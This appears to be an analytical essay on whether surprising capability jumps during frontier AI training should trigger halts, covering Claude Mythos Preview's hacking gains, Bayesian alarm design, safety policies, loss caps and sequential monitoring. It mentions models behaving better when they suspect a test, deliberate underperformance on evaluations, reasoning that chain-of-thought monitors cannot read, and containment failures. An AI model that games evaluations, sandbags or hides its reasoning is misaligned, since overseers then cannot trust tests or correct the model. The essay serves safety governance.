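However, alignment did not collapse as Soares predicts. Even the early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic considers the final version its best-aligned model to that point on nearly every measure. It also thinks this model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had developed. It compares the model to an expert mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the expert for harder climbs. Alignment seems to have improved, but the possible damage from each failure grew faster than alignment improved, and the safety tests fell behind.

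Soares disagrees. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes his reaction that Anthropic had superficially trained away warning signs. Behavioural tests can't fully settle this, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. In about 29 percent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview's internal workings suggested that the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Results from its successor, Mythos 5, don't give much support to either side. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 behaved slightly worse than Mythos Preview, about as well as Opus 4.8, and better than all other earlier Claude models.

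### Danger without a jump

Most recorded jumps involve harmless skills, such as adding numbers, repeating digits, judging grammar and simulating bouncing balls. This is weak evidence about dangerous skills, because researchers prefer to study tasks that are easy to measure and safe to publish. But it shows that jumps are a normal part of training, so an alarm that responds to every jump will often go off when nothing is wrong.

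Dangerous abilities can also grow steadily. AISI has experts estimate how long each of its cyber tasks would take a person, and it has timed people on over a third of the tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows from 16 minutes to about an hour in nine months and to eight hours in just under two years. The trend did not depend on one exceptional model, since the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn.

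A danger threshold could lie anywhere along such a curve, so a model could improve exactly as forecast and still become dangerous. Because these figures compare different models, they don't rule out jumps within a training run.

Large gains can also come after training has finished. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as giving a model a web browser, improving its prompts and having it choose the best of several answers. It compared them by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. When a technique involved extra training, that training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original run.

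The pattern has continued since those 2023 models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model got further in simulated attacks when it was allowed to write more, up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI expects that it would have improved further with a higher limit. For its time horizons, AISI uses a simple set-up and allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. This makes scores comparable over time, but AISI warns that it understates what the models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that limit, and all six on every attempt when the limit was removed.

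An alarm that compares checkpoints is poorly suited to catching gains made after training through better prompts and tools, because evaluators have to hold elicitation fixed to make the comparison. Stopping a training run wouldn't help either, because these gains come from a model that already exists. An alarm triggered by jumps also misses steady growth.

### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

Mythos Preview's hacking skills are the clearest public case of an apparent leap in a dangerous ability. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was good at finding vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser but had turned them into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. A month later, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had produced 181 exploits when they repeated the experiment. According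 to the system card, the test consisted of 250 attempts, which would make the success rate about 72 percent.

Other tests show a smaller gap when they give credit for partial progress.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Complete takeovers of open-source programs, in about 7,000 runs | 0 | 10 |
| Complete attacks on AISI's simulated company network, in 10 attempts | 0 | 3 |
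| Average steps completed in the same network attack, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Known vulnerabilities reproduced in CyberGym, a public test | 67% | 83% |

The first three rows count only complete successes, a measure that can jump even when the underlying skill improves more gradually. The last two rows show a large but less startling gain. The Firefox figure also counts much the same discovery many times, because nearly all of the successful attempts relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws from the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models.

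Sources differ on how unexpected Mythos Preview's gains were. Futurism's *Myth or Legend?* reports that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for simulated attacks, told Bloomberg that the team knew within hours that the model was different. AISI found that the model substantially exceeded both of the trends AISI had estimated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber tests into one index and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* argues that nobody should be surprised that Mythos Preview is above Anthropic's general capability trend, because it is larger than its predecessors. A trend based on release dates does not account for model size.

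Anthropic foresaw at least the direction of the change. In a March post on Firefox, it warned that models were unlikely to remain much worse at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them. But an early version of Mythos Preview had been in internal use since February 24, so the company may already have had a good idea of what was coming. The post gave no date or success rate to check the warning against. On the public evidence, Anthropic neither explicitly trained the model for these abilities nor published a forecast of their size. The gain was clearly above trend, but nobody outside the company can say whether it exceeded the company's own forecast.

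Part of the gain apparently came late. Epoch AI notes that some outsiders had tested an early checkpoint that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. This explains some of the public disagreement about whether there was a leap. AISI also tested a newer checkpoint, which completed the simulated company attack in six of ten attempts, up from three.

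The leap was clearer in some cyber skills than in others. Major organisations reported far more serious vulnerabilities after Anthropic's announcement, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

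The model was dangerous. It could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser when users directed it to. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a way to control a program remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that its ability to combine several partial exploits into a complete attack worried them most. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave access to organisations that maintain important software.

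The model had limits, though. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model could attack a well-protected one. In another outside test, the model failed to find any new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running programs. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that models tried and failed to get around some of the browser's layered defences.

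This gain surprised many people and was also dangerous, as the third premise would predict. But Anthropic restricted the model because of a set of working exploits, and would have had the same reason to do so if the model had been exactly on trend. The early surprise was modestly useful because the signs of unusual general ability prompted the company to look harder.

### OpenAI's surge in mathematics

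In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

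Even people inside the company seem to have been surprised, given 杨's report about problems that had occupied its researchers for years. Yet the direction was not hard to foresee, because mathematics suits reinforcement learning and newer models had already been scoring higher in maths than forecast.

The size of the surge was much harder to predict, partly because scores on FrontierMath could barely rise further. The model made progress on about 9 percent of the research problems it tried. Since such problems are close to all-or-nothing, a model only slightly less reliable at each step might have made progress on far fewer.

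The surge was not dangerous in itself, since an attacker can't use a theorem about waves, but a model this good at mathematics may also be good at something harmful. Someone who inferred this about OpenAI's models in October would have been right, because Astra had already reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. But OpenAI had tested hacking directly and confirmed this on September 1, five weeks before it posted the manuscripts. It would have learned nothing new about hacking from an alarm triggered by the mathematics.

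These two cases can't show how often unforeseen gains are dangerous. People remember Mythos Preview largely because it was dangerous, and nobody keeps a public list of checkpoints that exceeded their forecasts and turned out to be harmless.

### How much an alarm should change the odds

Without such a list, one can only work out how reliable an alarm would have to be. Suppose 1 percent of checkpoints are dangerous, meaning they have passed a danger threshold or will do so before the next test, and that an alarm on unforeseen gains goes off for 80 percent of these. The table shows the results for 10,000 checkpoints, 100 of them dangerous, at two false-alarm rates.

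| | 10% of harmless checkpoints trigger the alarm | 1% of harmless checkpoints trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms for dangerous checkpoints | 80 | 80 |
| Alarms for harmless checkpoints | 990 | 99 |
| Chance of danger after an alarm | 7% | 45% |
| Chance of danger without an alarm | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The alarm catches the same dangerous checkpoints in both columns, but about 13 of every 14 alarms in the first column are false. Harmless checkpoints are so common there that the small share that trigger the alarm outnumber the dangerous ones. A 7 percent chance of danger is still seven times the starting figure, and it may be too high to ignore if the danger is severe enough.

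The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of danger after an alarm = odds before × (share of dangerous checkpoints that trigger it ÷ share of harmless checkpoints that trigger it)

The ratio in brackets is 8 in the first column and 80 in the second. The third premise is, in effect, that this ratio is greater than 1. If it is exactly 1, the alarm goes off at the same rate for dangerous and harmless checkpoints, so it provides no evidence of danger.

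Both shares depend on how the developer builds the alarm. A developer that tracks many tests could easily have a false-alarm rate above 10 percent. In the earlier example, each of 66 tests has a 10 percent chance of beating its forecast range. If the results were independent and any one test could trigger the alarm, it would go off at 99.9 percent of harmless checkpoints. In practice, the tests overlap, so the rate would be lower, but still far above 10 percent.

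The estimate that the alarm catches 80 percent of dangerous checkpoints may be optimistic, because the alarm misses abilities that improve as predicted. If most dangerous abilities improve that way and the alarm catches 20 percent of dangerous checkpoints, then with a 10 percent false-alarm rate, a checkpoint that sets off the alarm has only a 2 percent chance of being dangerous.

The starting odds matter just as much. If a model was already close to a danger threshold and the developer put the chance of danger at 10 percent before the test, the alarm in the first column would raise it to 47 percent instead of 7. The same surprise therefore deserves a much stronger reaction on a hacking test the model has nearly mastered than on a grammar test.

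All of these figures are calculated as if the alarm were the developer's only evidence, but the developer also knows the model's score. Models with high scores are more likely to be dangerous, and models that beat their forecasts tend to have high scores, so some of the evidence that seems to come from the alarm comes from the score. We would have to compare models that all scored 52 to isolate the effect of the surprise. Suppose 20 percent of the dangerous ones had beaten their forecasts, compared with 10 percent of the harmless ones. The ratio would then be 2, and learning that a model had beaten its forecast would raise a 1 percent chance of danger to about 2 percent.

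## What safety policies and proposed laws do about a surprising checkpoint

If a surprise adds little to what the score already shows, a sensible rule should depend mainly on the score. Developers' safety policies mostly work that way. They call for action when a model reaches a named capability level before the protections for that level are ready, whether or not anyone expected the result. Newer proposals would limit the loss, the compute or the speed at which capabilities grow. Of these, a limit on speed is closest to a rule about surprises.

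### Thresholds in developers' policies

In December 2025, METR compared the safety policies of twelve developers. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight included conditions for halting development. METR describes those conditions as commitments to stop if a capability of concern emerges before the developer has the right protections in place. A model that crosses a threshold can therefore keep training if the developer's protections are good enough. Run A from the earlier example could also keep training after its 22-point jump, because it was 8 points short of the threshold.

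Anthropic's policy pairs each capability threshold with required safeguards. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then determines the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. OpenAI has two capability levels. A model at "High" needs safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model at "Critical", the level Astra reached in 2026, needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A surprising checkpoint is most likely to interrupt an OpenAI run if it suggests the model may be Critical.

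In METR's comparison of safety policies, Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting a release but none for halting development. Meta said more plainly than most that it would stop developing a model if the model reached Meta's critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk.

Thresholds are useful only if someone tests often enough to notice when a model crosses one. Early versions of the policies reportedly called for new tests each time effective compute grew by a set factor, which was two for OpenAI, four for Anthropic and six for Google DeepMind. The table shows what these intervals would mean for a run that uses the same amount of compute every day and ends with a test. The loss figures use the earlier illustrative exponent of 0.05.

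| Growth in effective compute between tests | Tests during a hundredfold increase | Fall in loss between tests | Last test before the end of a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (OpenAI) | 6 | 3% | Day 50 |
| 4 times (Anthropic) | 3 | 7% | Day 25 |
| 6 times (Google DeepMind) | 2 | 9% | Day 17 |

Each successive multiple of compute takes longer to complete, so a developer that followed only the sixfold rule could go 83 days without a test. That is long enough for a skill to appear and improve a lot. Anthropic's more recent practice of testing several snapshots during a run gives it a better chance of noticing a new skill.

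Developers can cover the gap between tests with a safety buffer, acting at a warning level below the level they consider dangerous. Suppose a developer tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and estimates that its model would become dangerous at a fivefold increase, so the next test should come in time. If the model has just improved much faster than forecast, it might become dangerous at a threefold increase, and the developer should bring the next test forward.

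### Rules in the EU and California

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, also uses levels. Under a measure that METR quotes, signatories define tiers for each systemic risk based on what a model can do. They may also use other criteria, such as what the model tends to do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. If a checkpoint jumped past the highest tier, the developer would need to define a new one, and setting it sensibly would require working out what the next serious danger was.

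California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Since each developer chooses its own thresholds, two companies could respond differently to the same surprising checkpoint and both meet this requirement.

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, which may now exclude some of the most capable models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that most Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than this, often much less, including models that advanced the frontier. Since June, Anthropic has been asking lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵.

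Compute was a better guide to a model's capabilities when lawmakers chose it. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, and more pretraining consistently produced stronger models. Developers now also get large gains from synthetic data, reasoning training and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that lawmakers in the United States, the EU, Britain and China were relying largely on the assumption that AI would become more capable through bigger pretraining runs.

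### Caps on compute

Some people would still rather cap compute than capability. A developer can calculate how many operations a run will use before starting it, so a fixed cap needs no capability forecast. A fluke on a test can't trigger the cap, but neither can a real jump in capability. If new algorithms are six times as efficient as old ones, a run of 10²⁶ operations with the new algorithms produces a model as capable as a run of 6 × 10²⁶ with the old ones. A cap at 10²⁶ would allow the first run and forbid the second.

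Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run passing 10²⁶ operations as AI makes research more productive. A METR researcher quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase considers loss a better basis for limits than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency.

This objection is weaker against a cap on all the compute a company uses for research, since researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), argues that rules should limit AI research as a whole, and that limits on what a company's models can do leave it free to accumulate better algorithms. Stein-Perlman prefers a compute cap, followed by mandatory delays before new models go into use.

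### Pausing together

A developer that stops alone may fall behind competitors that keep training. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) suggests that developers pause together. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the other developers, who pause related work. The developers analyse the capability, put precautions in place and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement between companies, a shared auditor or the law. Antitrust law is an obstacle, because competitors that agree to stop working may look like a cartel.

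Evidence of danger triggers a pause under this scheme, and surprising results would be hard to use as the trigger instead. Suppose that five developers each test 20 checkpoints a year and that 10 percent of harmless checkpoints set off an alarm. If any alarm paused everyone, the industry would stop about ten times a year over harmless checkpoints. Developers would probably leave the agreement or set their forecasts so high that no result could exceed them.

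### A shared limit on loss

Pachocki proposes a limit based on a model's loss, which is easier to forecast than its capabilities. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss, perhaps combined with other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki hopes developers would then set further limits in the same way.

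Pachocki does not claim to know what models will be able to do at the next levels of loss, but the proposal still sets the trigger at an agreed loss. A developer would have to stop there even if every checkpoint had matched its forecast, and would not have to stop earlier because of a surprising test score. According to 机器之心, Pachocki values loss because it is a single number that reflects many abilities, does not max out as benchmarks do, and is available before the riskier RL stage begins.

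One practical problem with a loss limit is that companies' loss figures aren't comparable. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. 机器之心 gives Anthropic's published losses as 0.313 for Claude 1, released in March 2023, and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. A naive limit of 0.70 would have stopped Anthropic before its first Claude model. Tokens explain only part of the difference between companies, because each also measures loss on its own code.

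Evaluators can remove the tokenizer's effect by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Two models can predict the same code equally well but have different losses per token. If one model splits 1,000 bytes of code into 250 tokens with a loss of 0.80 nats each, and another splits it into 400 tokens with a loss of 0.50 nats each, both have a total loss of 200 nats, or 0.29 bits per byte. In reply to Davidmanheim's objection, people from OpenAI said that such an adjustment was not hard and that they had not yet made a specific proposal.

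The companies would also need a common text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could build one fairly easily. It would have to stay secret, or companies could train their models on it. Even then, it would favour a company whose training data happened to resemble it.

### Three drawbacks of a loss limit

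Kaplan shares Pachocki's aim of keeping AI from improving itself without human oversight, but sees three problems with using loss as a limit.

The first problem with a cap on base-model loss is that it misses gains from RL. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open reasoning models whose base models had equal loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the open-model frontier, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. Scores at the leading companies have been rising by about 19 points a year, so if that ratio held for them, their scores would still rise by about 10 points a year under a cap. Ivanov isn't sure that it would hold. Companies under a cap would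 also put more effort into RL, so the real slowdown might be smaller.

The second problem is that developers could raise the loss on purpose. According to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's argument, a company could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or train the model on an objective other than predicting the next token. Either could make the loss look worse without making the model worse after RL. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company would lose almost nothing by doing this. To lower a general capability score, it would have to sell a worse product or misreport the result, which auditors have a better chance of catching.

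Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, because −ln 0 is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have more trouble with a company that had a plausible research reason for changing its tokenizer or training objective. Davidmanheim grants that sabotage would be easy but thinks loss is still harder to game than most of the alternatives.

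Kaplan's third objection is that a loss limit could make models less safe, because companies would train smaller base models harder with RL. A flaw in one reward can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, so it has many chances to make such a mistake. 机器之心 reports misalignment scores from an automated audit of four models that went through the same later training. The scores (lower is better) were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest base model, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had the strongest.

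Four models are little evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which could have improved its score. Stronger base models also pose a risk because they can do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has found that its models can do a wider range of tasks without written reasoning as loss falls, and that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is somewhat harder to read than its predecessors'. Kaplan replies that monitor models will improve too, which may be true, but even a better monitor can't read reasoning that isn't written down.

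Any limit on training may also lead to another unexpected jump. Lorica notes that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues call the unused progress an overhang, and say that if the limit ended, or a company broke it, capabilities could rise very quickly towards the level they would have reached without it. The first checkpoints after a long halt might therefore show large gains on every test, partly because of the halt. Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit would do more good than harm, since it would allow more time and could be the first version of a better standard. They would prefer a limit that also restricted work on pretraining algorithms.

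Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with other measures, including general capability scores after RL, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also supports a cooling-off period, an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait some days before using it for capabilities research, to give evaluators time to test it. The wait would apply to every new frontier model, so nobody would have to decide whether a result was surprising.

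### The AI Futures Project's plan

The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, sets out four ways for the US government to slow frontier development in *How to pace the US frontier*. It describes the proposals as tentative.

The simplest option is a temporary pause, in which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models. They could still prepare training data for later, but not train a new frontier model. The second option would let some research continue. Companies might have to devote at least 70 percent of their computing power to customers and 25 percent to safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving 5 percent for improving capabilities. The government would measure capabilities, perhaps with an index like Epoch AI's, and adjust those shares.

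Under the second option, an unexpected gain would show that the shares were not slowing progress as much as planned, and the government could tighten them without deciding whether the particular model was dangerous. The government would have to guard against companies that deliberately made their models underperform in tests. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could probably detect this by training a model further on the tested tasks and by using AI auditors to search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

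Under the third option, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule doesn't depend on a forecast, and it automatically becomes stricter when progress is fast. A nine-month delay keeps researchers about 14 points behind the newest model if capability scores rise by 18 points a year, and 27 points behind if they rise by 36.

The AI Futures Project thinks the fourth option, a limit on risk, would work best if the government could run it well. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's activities would cause an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a limit of, for example, 1 percent a month. The group admits that this limit is very high. Three companies at 1 percent a month would together create a 42 percent chance of catastrophe over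 a year and a half. The group compares this with aviation, where the US regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

This option deals with surprising checkpoints most directly. To keep their estimated risk low, companies might need plans for what to do if "the next training run ends up more capable than expected". A company with a good plan could get a lower risk estimate before any surprise happened. But the assessors would have to turn uncertain judgements into a number, under pressure from companies that want it to be small.

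### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three American proposals, none of them law as of December 4, 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organisations to do the testing.

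The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally and again before release. The earlier test matters for a surprising model because its developer may want to use it for research long before selling it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

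The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, require companies to state and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or bounds on development inputs such as compute. A bound on capability growth is the closest these bills come to a rule against unexpected jumps. A developer that promised a rise of at most five points and found a rise of 20 would have broken its bound, even if the model had not reached a danger threshold.

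The effect of a bound would depend largely on what CAISI chose to measure. A bound of ten points per checkpoint would miss Run B's steady climb past the danger threshold, just as an alarm on sudden jumps would. OpenAI's loss fell several times faster in 2026 while general capability scores kept to their previous trend, so a bound on loss could have stopped the company when a bound on capability scores might not have. If companies proposed their own bounds, they would have an incentive to make them loose.

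The emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act have a different trigger. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, says in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that they are for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A jump in scores could prompt an official to look for such a danger but would be weak evidence of one. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to order emergency halts, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force. Until then, officials could stop a company but would have few of the routine tests they would need to decide when to do so.

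Outside evaluators may be in place sooner. The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to Hashim and colleagues. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, who could test unreleased models with access similar to employees'. If these evaluators could also see the developer's forecasts, they could check whether a result that surprised the public had also surprised the developer.

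### Stops that have already happened

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, 2026, when the company this time halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Like the August pause, this one followed a containment failure, not an unexpected test score.

OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, so most of any delay would come from noticing a problem and deciding what to do about it. This speed makes it easier to justify taking a little time to check first, provided the model has no access to anything it could damage in the meantime.

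On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting model weights from theft, 机器之心 reports. A planned delay gives safety teams time to prepare before a run begins, but it can't help with a surprise halfway through one. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September is a closer example of how to handle that, though a well-prepared developer should need less time to check whether a surprising gain on an automated test is real.

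## Designing an alarm and matching the response to the evidence

A developer should decide before the run starts what counts as a surprising score and how to respond to one. Once the result is in, people know which answer would keep an expensive run going, and that could bias their judgment. A written plan also makes it easier to judge the last two premises of the argument for halting: that ordinary review would come too late, and that stopping would reduce the danger at acceptable cost. Both depend on how often the alarm is wrong and what the developer does when it goes off.

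### What to write down before the run

A usable plan has four parts:

1. A forecast for every test at every checkpoint, with a central estimate, a range and the method behind them. The forecast has to allow for planned changes in training. The developers of *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for maths and search, gave successive checkpoints the same kind of brief fine-tuning and then tested them. The score on MATH-500 rose from 36 percent at the end of general pretraining to 74 percent at the end of the next stage. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have set off an alarm over a gain the developers were trying to produce.
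2. A fixed set of tests, with fixed prompts, tools, token limits and grading software. If someone improves the tools during the run, evaluators use both versions on the same checkpoint.
3. A rule for what counts as a surprise, such as a score more than 6 points above the central estimate.
4. A response, with a deadline and the name of the person who decides.

Some developers already write down their test methods and scoring criteria in advance, according to the Frontier Model Forum. This stops people from adjusting the criteria after seeing a result. The Forum warns that evaluators often discover a test's flaws only while running it, so a rigid plan can be a bad idea. Allowing changes but recording them in a dated log would keep most of the benefit of planning in advance. The Forum also describes keeping the people who run the tests separate from those who build the model and those who decide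 how to respond.

Frequent testing need not slow the run if evaluators use separate machines. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), a paper on a model for European languages, reports using this setup.

### A thousand chances of a false alarm

Suppose a developer runs 40 tests at each of 25 checkpoints and compares the 1,000 results with their forecast ranges. If each result has a 2.5 percent chance of landing above its range in an ordinary run, the developer should expect 25 false alarms, or an average of one per checkpoint.

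If forecast errors follow a bell curve, a false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent per comparison puts the bar about 2 standard deviations above the forecast. To cut the chance of any false alarm in the whole run to about 5 percent, the developer can divide that 5 percent among the 1,000 comparisons. Each comparison then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a false alarm, which puts the bar at 3.9 standard deviations. The table shows the effect if the standard deviation is 1.5 points.

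| | Bar at 2 standard deviations | Bar at 3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms expected per run | 25 | 0.05 |
| Excess over forecast that sets off the alarm | 3 points | 6 points |
| True excess that the alarm catches 80% of the time | 4.2 points | 7.1 points |

The last row is higher because bad luck can lower a score. A model whose true ability is exactly 6 points above forecast would set off the stricter alarm only half the time.

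For large jumps this is a worthwhile tradeoff, because the stricter threshold removes nearly all the false alarms and only doubles the smallest jump the developer can detect. Run A in the earlier example was 12 points above its forecast, so it would have triggered the alarm at either threshold.

But 1.5 points is optimistic for the tests that matter most. On a test of 41 tasks, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of 8 points, which would put the stricter bar 31 points above forecast. Four attempts per task would roughly halve both figures. The standard deviation also has to include the forecaster's errors, which more attempts can't reduce. If forecasts are typically off by 5 points, the stricter bar can't sensibly be less than about 20 points above forecast. A developer who has measured noise on 20 or 30 checkpoints also can't know how common a 1-in-20,000 error is.

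An option that takes fewer resources is to keep the lower bar and repeat the test before responding. If the errors were pure noise, the chance that both results clear the bar would be 1 in 1,600, so the developer would expect 0.6 false alarms per run instead of 25. Repeating the test doesn't correct a bad forecast, though, because the second score will also differ from it.

### Adding up evidence across checkpoints

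Testing each checkpoint in isolation ignores evidence that builds up across checkpoints. A model that scores 3 points above forecast five times in a row is much more surprising than one that does so once. Statisticians have long used running totals to detect such patterns. In one such method, CUSUM, the evaluator adds up how far each score exceeds the forecast, subtracts a small allowance each time and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applies CUSUM to a language model's checkpoints to find when its sensitivity to grammar changed.

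Newer methods also control the chance of a false alarm however often someone checks the data. Ordinary significance tests don't, because they assume the amount of data was fixed in advance, as *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out. The newer methods use e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes as the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the hypothesis is false.

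Here the hypothesis is that the model is no better than forecast. If z is the number of standard deviations by which a score exceeds the forecast, one suitable e-value is

e = exp(2z − 2)

With normally distributed errors, this averages 1 or less as long as the hypothesis is true. The evaluator multiplies the e-values from successive checkpoints:

M = e₁ × e₂ × e₃ × …

If the hypothesis is true, the chance that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α, which is known as Ville's inequality. An alarm threshold of 20 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses the inequality to monitor whether a model's predictions remain reliable.

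Suppose a model scores 3 points above forecast at every checkpoint and the standard deviation is again 1.5 points. Then z is 2 and each e-value is about 7.4, so M is typically about 7, 55, 403, 2,981 and 22,026 at the first five checkpoints. An evaluator with one test and a known starting point would raise the alarm at the second checkpoint.

With 40 tests, and a departure that could begin at any of 25 checkpoints, the evaluator can start a new product for each test at each checkpoint and average all 1,000. An average of e-values is also an e-value, so the threshold stays at 20. A single product can raise the average to 20 by reaching 20,000, which takes about five checkpoints in this example. The single-checkpoint threshold of 3.9 standard deviations would flag the same model only about 14 percent of the time over those five checkpoints.

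Sequential monitoring therefore works well for detecting a slow overshoot. It is a little slower to detect a single large jump, since a lasting 6-point gain would typically take two checkpoints to reach 20,000. A developer could use both rules and allow each a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm per run.

E-values also suit the investigation after an alarm, when evaluators choose each new test based on the last result. The guarantee that e-values provide doesn't depend on a fixed sampling plan, according to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026).

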